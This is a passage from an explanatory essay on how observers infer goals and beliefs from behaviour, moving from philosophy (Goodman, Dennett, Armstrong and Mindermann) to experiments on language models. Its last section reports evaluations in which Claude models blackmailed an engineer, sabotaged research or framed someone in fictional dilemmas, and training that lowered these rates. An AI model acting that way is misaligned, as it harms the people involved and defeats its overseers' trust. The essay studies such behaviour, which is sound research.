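r is the original reward for taking action a in situation s, and s′ is the next situation. The function Φ assigns any number to each situation, E is the average over what might happen next, and γ is how much the next step counts compared with this one. In the example, γ is 1, and Φ is 10 in the larder and zero everywhere else. When the system leaves a situation, it loses the reward that Φ added when it entered.

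*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a theorem, credited to Magnac and Thesmar, that this is the only ambiguity left for an observer if the surroundings and the system's way of choosing are known and fixed. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rewards related in this way can still lead to different behaviour once actions have different effects. An observer can therefore tell them apart by changing what actions do, as the experimenter did by reversing the ice under the mouse.

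### Cheese until the tests end

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman published what he called the new riddle of induction. He invented the word *grue*, which applies to a thing if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every green emerald examined before that date is therefore also grue. Yet "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" give conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined afterwards.

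One can do the same with goals. Suppose a mouse must choose between cheese and a door in a series of new mazes, and it always chooses the cheese. An observer proposes that its goal is to reach the cheese until the tests end, and then the door. This goal is contrived, but unlike the list of ten turns, it makes a definite prediction in every new maze. It also passes every test that the plain goal of reaching the cheese passes.

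More tests can still make the plain goal more probable. Suppose its rivals all have the form "reach the cheese in the first n mazes, then the door", with one rival for each n. The observer gives the plain goal a probability of one half and divides the other half among the rivals in proportion to 1/(n(n + 1)). If the mouse chooses the cheese in the first 100 mazes, that rules out every rival with n below 100. The remaining rivals have only a hundredth of the rivals' original half, so the plain goal now has a probability of 99%, and choosing the cheese in further mazes would raise it. But infinitely many rivals remain after any number of mazes. The odds between the plain goal and any one of them, such as the goal of switching after 1,000 mazes, do not change until the mouse reaches the first maze where the two goals predict different choices, which in this example is maze 1,001.

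The goal with the words "until the tests end" is harder to rule out, because no test can take place after the tests have ended. Suppose those extra words take 20 bits to state. A prior that halves the weight of a goal for each extra bit then makes this goal about a million times less likely than the plain one. That ratio stays the same however many mazes the observer uses, so the preference for the plain goal depends entirely on simplicity.

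However, which hypothesis is simpler depends on the language used to state it. Suppose *chor* means the cheese until the tests end and the door afterwards, and *deese* means the door until the tests end and the cheese afterwards. People who grew up with these words could say simply that the mouse wants chor. To express our hypothesis, they would have to say that it wants chor until the tests end and deese afterwards. The choice of language usually matters little when the record is long, but here both goals fit the record equally well however long it gets, so the choice of language still decides which one we favor.

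Goodman's own solution was to prefer the words that people have used successfully in past predictions. "Green" has a long record and "grue" has none. This describes our practice accurately, but people who had always spoken of chor could defend their word the same way.

An observer of mice has a better reason to reject the contrived goal. A mouse would need to detect that the tests had ended in order to switch to the door, and nothing known about its senses or ancestry would explain that ability. (If a system could tell tests from ordinary life, the rival goal would deserve more weight.) An opponent can reply that mouse brains work as we think they do only until the tests end. But this is a doubt about biology, and one could raise the same doubt about gravity. Goodman's riddle therefore gives no special reason to distrust goals. A defender of Dennett's reply needs only the preference for simple,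 familiar descriptions that every science relies on.

### Opposite goals, same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann found an ambiguity specific to goals. They assume the observer knows exactly what a person would do in every situation, which leaves nothing to predict, so Goodman's riddle does not arise. The observer still cannot tell what the person wants, because behaviour depends both on what people want and on how well they pursue it.

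A *planner* is the link between a person's wants and their behaviour, including all their biases and blunders. It is a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, so that p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them, because a planner can return that policy whatever the reward.

In the paper's example, Alice and Bob are playing poker. Alice can call, in which case the better hand wins the money, or fold, in which case Bob takes it. Only one of the 990 pairs of cards Bob could hold would beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. The table lists five explanations for her call, the last of which is that she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by letting him win.

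| What Alice wants | How she chooses | Whose hand she thinks is better | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| To win the money | Takes the best action | Hers | Calls |
| Bob to win the money | Takes the worst action | Hers | Calls |
| Nothing | Calls whatever she wants | Either | Calls |
| To call | Takes the best action | Either | Calls |
| Bob to win the money | Takes the best action | Bob's | Calls |

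Another test can separate the explanation in the last row from the one in the first. When Alice sees that Bob's cards are weaker, she will call if she wants the money and fold if she wants to flatter him. But an Alice who wants Bob to win and always takes the worst action for that goal will also call. In every game they play, she will behave the same as an Alice who wants the money, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the policy unchanged. Maximum entropy goal-directedness has the same ambiguity, since reversing the signs of both β and U leaves the score unchanged.

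An observer can also extend the third and fourth rows to everything Alice would ever do. Either she follows her policy and wants nothing, or her only wish is to follow it. Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like these degenerate. A preference for simplicity doesn't rule them out, because their descriptions are very short. An observer can build one by taking the shortest description of any planner and reward that fit Alice's behaviour, running it to get her policy, and adding a brief instruction such as "do this whatever the reward". The result can be only slightly longer than the original description, and the reversed pair adds little more than two minus signs to that description.

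A "slightly longer" description can still be much less probable. Twenty bits is very little compared with a description of everything a person would do, but, as with the extra words about the tests, it can mean odds of a million to one. Occam's razor might therefore still select the sensible pair if it happened to be the shortest description of all. For this reason, Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible pair is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which parts of a person's behaviour are mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair must state how much of each offer was an error. Observers from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, and people sometimes change their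 minds about which choice was rational.

They present this part of the argument as a conjecture. It shows that the sensible pair is long, but not that it is longer than every other description of human behaviour, which is complicated too. If people really do have desires and pursue them with limited skill, then describing the desires and the limits may be the shortest way to describe what people do. The argument may also prove too much, since a physicist could likewise put the entire history of the universe into the initial conditions and make the laws trivial, or the other way round, and few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

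Neither objection rules out the reversed pair, which is always about as long as the sensible one. Several obvious repairs also fall short. Counting running time as well as length does not rule out the pair in which Alice wants nothing, since it takes no longer to run than her policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated does not help either, because an observer could meet the requirement by using one degenerate pair in half of all situations and another in the rest. Assuming that people are rational except for random slips does exclude the reversed pair, but when people make the same mistake repeatedly, an observer who assumes this will conclude that they wanted the result.

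Looking inside Alice may help us tell which goal she has. She seems to want the money if she calculates her chances from the cards and calls when they exceed one half, and she seems to want Bob to win if she judges him by his manner and calls when her chances are below one half. This works only if the parts of her brain that appear to represent cards and chances really do so, the same difficulty as with the barrister's internal states.

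Dennett's procedure excludes the reversed pair because the observer begins by assuming rationality and revises downward. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a *normative assumption*, which observers bring to behaviour and cannot learn from it. They don't object to such assumptions. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

It is also doubtful that the reversed pair describes a different goal. Engineers often say that a machine minimises costs when they could equally say that it maximises rewards. On Anders Celsius's original thermometer, water boiled at 0 degrees and froze at 100, and the thermometer worked for anyone who knew which way the scale ran. Similarly, "she wants Bob to win and always does the worst thing for it" may just be a perverse way of saying that Alice wants money.

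This answer does not extend to ordinary mistakes. The boy at the lemonade stand gave Stich two cents too little in change. We can say that he wanted to give the right change and got the sum wrong, or that he wanted to give exactly what he gave. Dennett described a mechanical version of this problem, in which two people agree about everything a device will do but think it is running different programs, so they disagree about which outputs are errors. He said the question of which program it is really running has no answer.

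### One policy, many imagined worlds

Armstrong and Mindermann take the person's surroundings as given. McGregor and colleagues also let the observer choose the system's beliefs about its surroundings. They prove that a policy is deterministic exactly when it is the only optimal policy in some teleo-environment, which is an imagined world with its own definition of success.

Usually many teleo-environments fit the same policy. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that consistent preferences among gambles determine a person's utilities except for the choice of zero and unit, the same two choices left open in Davidson's thermometer example. But *Formalising the intentional stance 1* points out that the teleo-environments for a single policy can be very different. A mouse that always turns left may believe that there is cheese on the left, or an owl on the right, or that it will lose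 all hope of success unless it turns left.

Requiring the observer to be consistent over time does not reduce the number of goals that fit. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a teleo-environment suits a policy now, an updated version will suit the rest of the policy after each new observation, though this can fail if the system has a limited memory. The update follows Bayes' rule, with the added assumption that the system has not yet succeeded. Consistency therefore prevents the lectern's defender from inventing a new belief whenever the porters arrive, but it doesn't exclude any of the goals that fitted the whole policy at the start.

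Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose a stricter alternative to comparing predictions, for an observer who can see a system's internal states. The observer matches each state to a set of beliefs, then checks that the states change as those beliefs should and that the system acts optimally given those beliefs. This check would expose a goal that fits some behaviour only by chance, but *Formalising the intentional stance 1* notes that interpretations of this kind are not unique either.

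None of this refutes Dennett, because he never held that a system has a goal whenever its behaviour is optimal for one. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* calls the stance's unequal usefulness a "crucial missing component". But a measure of usefulness based on length would not show whether the mouse turns left to reach the cheese or to avoid the owl on the right, because the two explanations are equally short. Telling them apart requires showing the mouse that there is no owl and seeing whether it still turns left.

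### The case against objective measurement

Rajcic and Søgaard draw a broader conclusion from ambiguities like these. They accept that several interpretations of a system can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. They therefore argue that a measurement of goal-directedness shows only how well a modelling framework fits a system, not an underlying property of the system.

Much of their case concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece or any piece, and it may want to eat it now or keep it for later. A tennis player may want to win, or to win within a certain time. If a goal is described by a list of statements, an observer can always add another to get a narrower goal, and the same behaviour may fit both.

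Experiments can answer many of these questions. If the only way to finish a match within the hour is to play shots that might lose it, the player's choice of shots will show which goal matters more. Another experiment is to replace the cheese with cream cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also mention an astronaut who learns that she is on her way to Venus, not the Evening Star, although they are the same planet. Even this difference can affect behaviour, because an astronaut who doesn't know they are the same will protest if mission control announces a change of course to Venus.

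Rajcic and Søgaard are right that there is always a finer question to ask, because after any set of tests someone can think of another detail that nobody has varied. This limits the resolution of the measurement but doesn't make it less objective. In the same way, a length measured in millimetres is objective even though the ruler cannot measure thousandths of a millimetre.

Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They infer that networks can achieve the same goal in so many ways that it leaves no recognisable mark, but they acknowledge that their classifiers may have been unsuitable. At most, the experiment counts against one way of finding goals by inspection, and it doesn't affect an observer who predicts behaviour.

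In 1991 Dennett had already considered a more extreme position, the philosopher Richard Rorty's view that the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders. On this view, ascribing beliefs and desires may seem to work only because people encourage one another to think it does. Dennett replied with a comparison to astrology, which also gives its followers an elaborate system of patterns. He wrote that nobody has become rich by betting on those patterns, only by selling them to others. On his own view, which he called mild realism, the patterns are there whether or not anyone notices them, but when two fit equally well, the choice is up to the observer.

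A mild realist can accept most of what Rajcic and Søgaard say. A mouse has no single score for goal-directedness, because the score depends on the observer's choice of variables, baseline and candidate goals. Once the observer has stated these choices, the score is no longer a matter of opinion, and anyone who does the calculation will find that the hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese beats a coin toss by 0.19 nats per move. Speed is similar, since a passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the ground, and both are measurable. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools in suitable settings, provided that the assumptions are stated. Their argument does succeed against anyone who reports a score without saying what it is relative to, or who takes a high score to show that the named goal is the only one that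 fits.

### When the choice between equivalent goals matters

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, describes a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as Einstein's equations require. No experiment could favour one theory over the other. For most purposes, the choice between them makes no practical difference, because an engineer who believed in the angels would put satellites into the same orbits. The exception, according to the post, is that someone who cared about angels might act differently if they thought angels existed.

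If two goals give the same predictions, including predictions about what would happen if the system's actions had different effects, an observer who only wants to predict the system can use either one. For example, an opponent can predict a chess computer's moves without knowing whether it wants to win or only wants to make the moves that a player who wanted to win would make.

The choice matters when someone tries to give a person what they want. One example in the discussion under the post is a man who drinks coffee every morning. He may want coffee, or he may want to drink less but be unable to wake up without it. Both accounts predict the same behavior, but a friend would buy him a coffee machine on the first account and help him cut down on the second. On a more disturbing account, everyone wants heroin and not trying it is a mistake, since people who do try it then behave as though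 they want it. This account can predict exactly what people do, but acting on it would be terrible.

Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem about a helper who has no idea what the right reward function is. Whatever the helper does, some possible reward function makes the loss at least half the largest possible loss.

Real helpers are seldom so ignorant, and they can often find a test. The man's friends could offer him another way to wake up. If he then gives up coffee and doesn't miss it, they have good evidence that he wanted it only to wake up. Someone could still insist that he wants coffee as much as ever and was mistaken to give it up, and no further observation of his behaviour would refute this. To reject the claim, his friends must assume that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want, especially something as easy to get as a cup of coffee.

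## Prediction tests of beliefs and goals in language models

The coffee drinker's friends can assume he is fairly good at getting what he wants, because they have long experience of people. Observers have much less experience of language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue the text they receive. In 2025 the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied a view like Dennett's to these programs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes their central claim that a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

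In a comment under a post by pauldfr, Goldstein compared beliefs and desires to tectonic plates. On his view, plates are real just in case the best geological theory includes them, and a system has beliefs and desires just in case the best theory of its behaviour includes those. He does not think this requires structured representations inside the system. On this view, Block's lookup table would presumably also have beliefs and desires, but only until it ran out of entries.

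Predicting behavior "well enough" is a weaker standard than being the "best theory" of it. Ascribing to a lectern the desire to stay wherever anyone puts it meets the first standard but not the second. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) attributes the stricter standard to Dennett. Under that standard, a test of language models needs a baseline as well as a success rate. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) looked for stable dispositions to act in language models and found the evidence inconclusive.

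### One number for a belief

In an essay on what would count as evidence, Wilder wrote that predictability alone is not enough. A belief should also connect different kinds of behaviour. If a model believes a patient is probably ill, that belief should affect the probability it states, the tests it recommends and the bets it accepts.

Smolin and Wilder gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical cases, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the Werewolf cases, it read part of a game whose players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves, and judged one of the players. In the social science cases, it read a description of an experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

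The researchers gave each model 16 prompts about every case. Three asked how likely the unknown fact was, and the other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of the 13 didn't specify how likely the fact had to be to justify a yes. The other 12 set four different probability thresholds, each in three ways: directly, as a bet, and by how much worse one error was than the other. For instance, a bet that wins four points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise has an expected value of 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1, where p is the probability of illness, so it is worth taking if p is above 20%. The threshold is the same if failing to screen a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one.

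Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. It stands for the model's degree of belief, for example that the patient is ill. For each yes-or-no decision j they assumed that

logit P(yes | z) = α_j + β_j × logit(z), with β_j > 0

where logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)). The numbers α_j and β_j belong to the question and stay the same for every patient, while z varies from patient to patient. Suppose a question has a threshold of 20% and β_j is 3. The model will then say yes 8% of the time if its degree of belief is 0.1, half the time if it is 0.2, and 83% of the time if it is 0.3.

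The formula deliberately restricts how z can be linked to the answers. Smolin and Wilder point out that if any link were allowed, one number could encode arbitrary behaviour. For example, if a model answers yes, no, yes, yes to the first four questions, an observer can write this as the binary number 0.1011 and add a digit for each further answer. If the first question depends only on the first digit, the second only on the second, and so on, then z can fit any set of answers perfectly. Such a z is like the list of the mouse's ten turns. Requiring β_j to be positive rules it out, because a higher z must then make every yes more likely. If a model tended to bet on illness in exactly the patients it called healthy, no choice of z would fit it well.

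They also tried two looser versions, one with two hidden numbers per case and one that replaced the straight-line formula with a flexible rising curve. Neither predicted the answers detectably better.

### From stated probabilities to bets

The researchers estimated the α's and β's from one set of cases. In new cases, they inferred z from the three judgements of likelihood and used it to predict the 13 held-out decisions. They also predicted the judgements from the decisions in the same way. They report a concordance index, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions ordered correctly (0.5 for guessing), and R², the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for. For highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 and R² between 60% and 90%. Less capable models scored much lower.

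These tests used new cases but familiar questions. For a harder test, Smolin and Wilder replaced the separate numbers for each question with a formula that all the questions shared:

logit P(yes | z) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Here τ is the threshold that the instruction implies, so the observer can calculate it for a kind of question the model has never answered. They fitted α and β to two of the three ways of presenting a decision and predicted the third. They did the same with the three domains, and then changed both the presentation and the domain at once. For the most capable models, the predictions still put nearly all the cases in the right order, and R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8, though it was lower when they predicted decisions about Werewolf from judgements of likelihood alone. An observer who had never seen one of these models bet could therefore predict fairly accurately which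 bets it would accept.

This transfer matters because R² uses a weak baseline, the average answer to each question. A stronger baseline that ascribes no beliefs might predict the decision to screen directly from the patient's age and medical history. It could do well on new patients, but a rule about medical history doesn't apply to a game of Werewolf. The rule "the model acts on the probability it states" does apply to both. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of a z inferred from all the other answers. But anyone who uses that rule is already treating the stated probability as a belief.

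Smolin and Wilder also checked whether a model's decisions contained information about the truth that its inferred belief, z, did not. If the decisions identified sick patients better than the inferred belief did, some of the model's knowledge would be guiding its actions independently of that belief. They found little sign of this in highly capable models.

Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent threshold, though this effect had largely disappeared in the strongest model. Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether the difference is irrational, since risk aversion would also explain it. Here again, behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish what a system wants from how well it pursues it.

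It is also unclear whether a belief belongs to the model or to a single conversation. Goldstein thinks that each conversation is its own agent, with its own beliefs and desires. To examine this, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five times and give a probability five times after each line of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Answers from one line still helped to predict decisions from another, though usually less well than answers from the same line. The model and the individual conversation are therefore both useful units for prediction, and an observer has to say which one an ascription is about.

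### Aims that the prompt supplies

Dennett's observer has to work out both what the mouse believes and what it wants, but in 12 of the 13 decisions in this experiment, the prompt told the model what to aim for. The experiment is good evidence that ascribing beliefs to capable models helps to predict how they carry out an instruction. It does not show that they have standing goals, which they would pursue across tasks without instructions. The remaining decision, an open question about screening, shows how cautious a model is about kidney disease, but such caution falls far short of a goal.

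Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for goals that nobody had given the models. They asked seven models to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted a utility to each outcome. These utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. On its own, this result might suggest that the models wanted some of these outcomes much more than others.

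They then told the models that they were competing to write the best essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation, and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if they won. Each model did the same task for an outcome it had ranked high and for one it had ranked low. Other language models judged the results without knowing the promised outcome. The judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

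The models could have done better work. When Zhou and Ackerman urged them to perform well, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, with reliable improvements in 25 of the 28 combinations. The models also took the sponsor into account, since they tended to write worse when the cause was harmful. They may have doubted that the sponsor would pay, in which case the failure would concern their beliefs and not their wants. But the simplest account is that the utilities describe how the models answer questions about outcomes. That account predicts the held-out choices just as well as ascribing wants does, and it gives no reason to expect a better essay.

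Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had more success with transfer. They had models play three games in which a player's own gain can conflict with the good of the group or the environment. They estimated how much weight each model gave to these interests, along with flaws such as short-sighted planning and a habit of repeating moves. Estimates from one game helped predict play in the others, whereas preferences measured by standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently help. But the researchers had assigned the preferences themselves by telling the models to play characters with 24 different sets of them, so the result extends the evidence about instructed aims to longer and more complicated tasks.

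### A maze written in symbols

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* also used an assigned goal, but the model had to pursue it over many moves. The model was GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. It received a grid of text symbols, with an instruction to reach the square marked G in as few steps as possible, and chose one move at a time. The grids measured from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and ranged from open floor to dense mazes.

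The researchers first changed the grids without changing their difficulty, by reflecting them, rotating them, swapping rows with columns, or exchanging the start and the goal. A list of turns that worked in the original grid would usually fail in the altered one, but the agent did about equally well in both. One would expect this if the agent was heading for G, but not if it merely favoured certain directions.

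The researchers also added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward it. In another maze, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it took the key in 67.3% of runs. The networks that Langosco and colleagues trained were also drawn to keys, but those networks had earned rewards by using them. The researchers suspect that their language model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in a game. But the attraction was weak. In the maze with the door removed, about 97% of the agent's moves were optimal and it nearly always reached G. An observer who ascribed the instructed goal to the agent would have predicted its behavior very well, and could have predicted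 it slightly better by adding a liking for keys.

The agent did worse in harder mazes, with 97.3% of its moves optimal in the smallest grids and 78.7% in the largest. The lower score may reflect a lack of ability rather than a weaker goal. On open floor the agent made an optimal move every time, which supports this explanation. The researchers left out mazes with hidden squares because even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model, kept retracing its steps in them, so failure there would have been weak evidence about the agent's goal.

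To separate ability from goals more directly, the researchers tried to read the agent's picture of the maze from its internal activity. They trained a *probe*, a small neural network that uses this activity to predict what is on each square. It was right about 70 to 75% of the time, compared with 39% for a simpler probe that could only add up weighted signals. The map was blurred, but on average it put the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions.

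The researchers then worked out the best moves on the decoded map. If a move is wrong in the real maze but right on this map, the agent may have been pursuing the goal with a mistaken picture of the maze. On average, 57.9% of the wrong moves were right on the decoded map. The share ranged from 37% in the densest mazes to 88% in fairly open ones. The researchers conclude that many failures came from poor representations of the maze, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

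That is plausible, but the decoded map should also predict the agent's moves. Averaged over the grid sizes, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map, while about 87% were optimal in the real maze. An observer who assumed that the agent saw the maze correctly would therefore have predicted more of its moves. Some of the 57.9% must also be due to chance, because a map with the goal in the wrong place will make some wrong moves count as optimal. Estimating how much is due to chance would require knowing how often a randomly chosen wrong move would have been optimal on the same map. When the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps matched more moves than the real maze did. A better fit was to be expected, however, because each extra position can make more moves count as correct.

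A readable map also doesn't prove that the agent uses it. The researchers replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts on a single layer, but replacing the activity in all the layers at once always did. The information that guides the agent therefore seems to be spread through the network, and the map that a probe reads from one layer may not be what the agent acts on.

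### Good conduct close to the training and far from it

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested them in fictional dilemmas where a model could reach its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, to avoid these actions. They measured the training material in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

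| Added training examples | Tokens | Misconduct in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| The model resists temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| It resists and discusses its ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasons | about 85 million | 1% |
| It advises users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit for many kinds of misconduct in other situations. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misconduct in the audit. The model trained to give advice did best in the audit, although it had seen far fewer examples, none of which put the model itself in such a dilemma.

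Suppose an observer sees a model's responses only to the test dilemmas and ascribes to it a settled unwillingness to harm people for its own ends. A rival hypothesis is that the model has only learned to refuse when a story of this kind offers the temptation. These dilemmas are non-distinguishing, like the mazes with the cheese in the corner, because both hypotheses predict refusal. Even a thousand new dilemmas of this kind would not favour either hypothesis.

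Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas of this kind, had a blackmail rate near zero, and Claude Opus 4.5, which was not, had a rate of zero. An observer relying on this test would have ascribed much the same values to both, but Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Even a small change to a dilemma can affect a model's behavior. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

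For a trained system, a test must differ from both the system's training and the data used to choose the hypothesis. Good conduct in the dilemmas alone supports a prediction about similar dilemmas, but an observer who calls it a general value is also predicting conduct that the test did not examine. The audit better supports ascribing a broad value to the model trained on advice, but it too covers a limited range of situations. In *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, Anthropic acknowledges that its audits cannot yet rule out situations in which a model would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.
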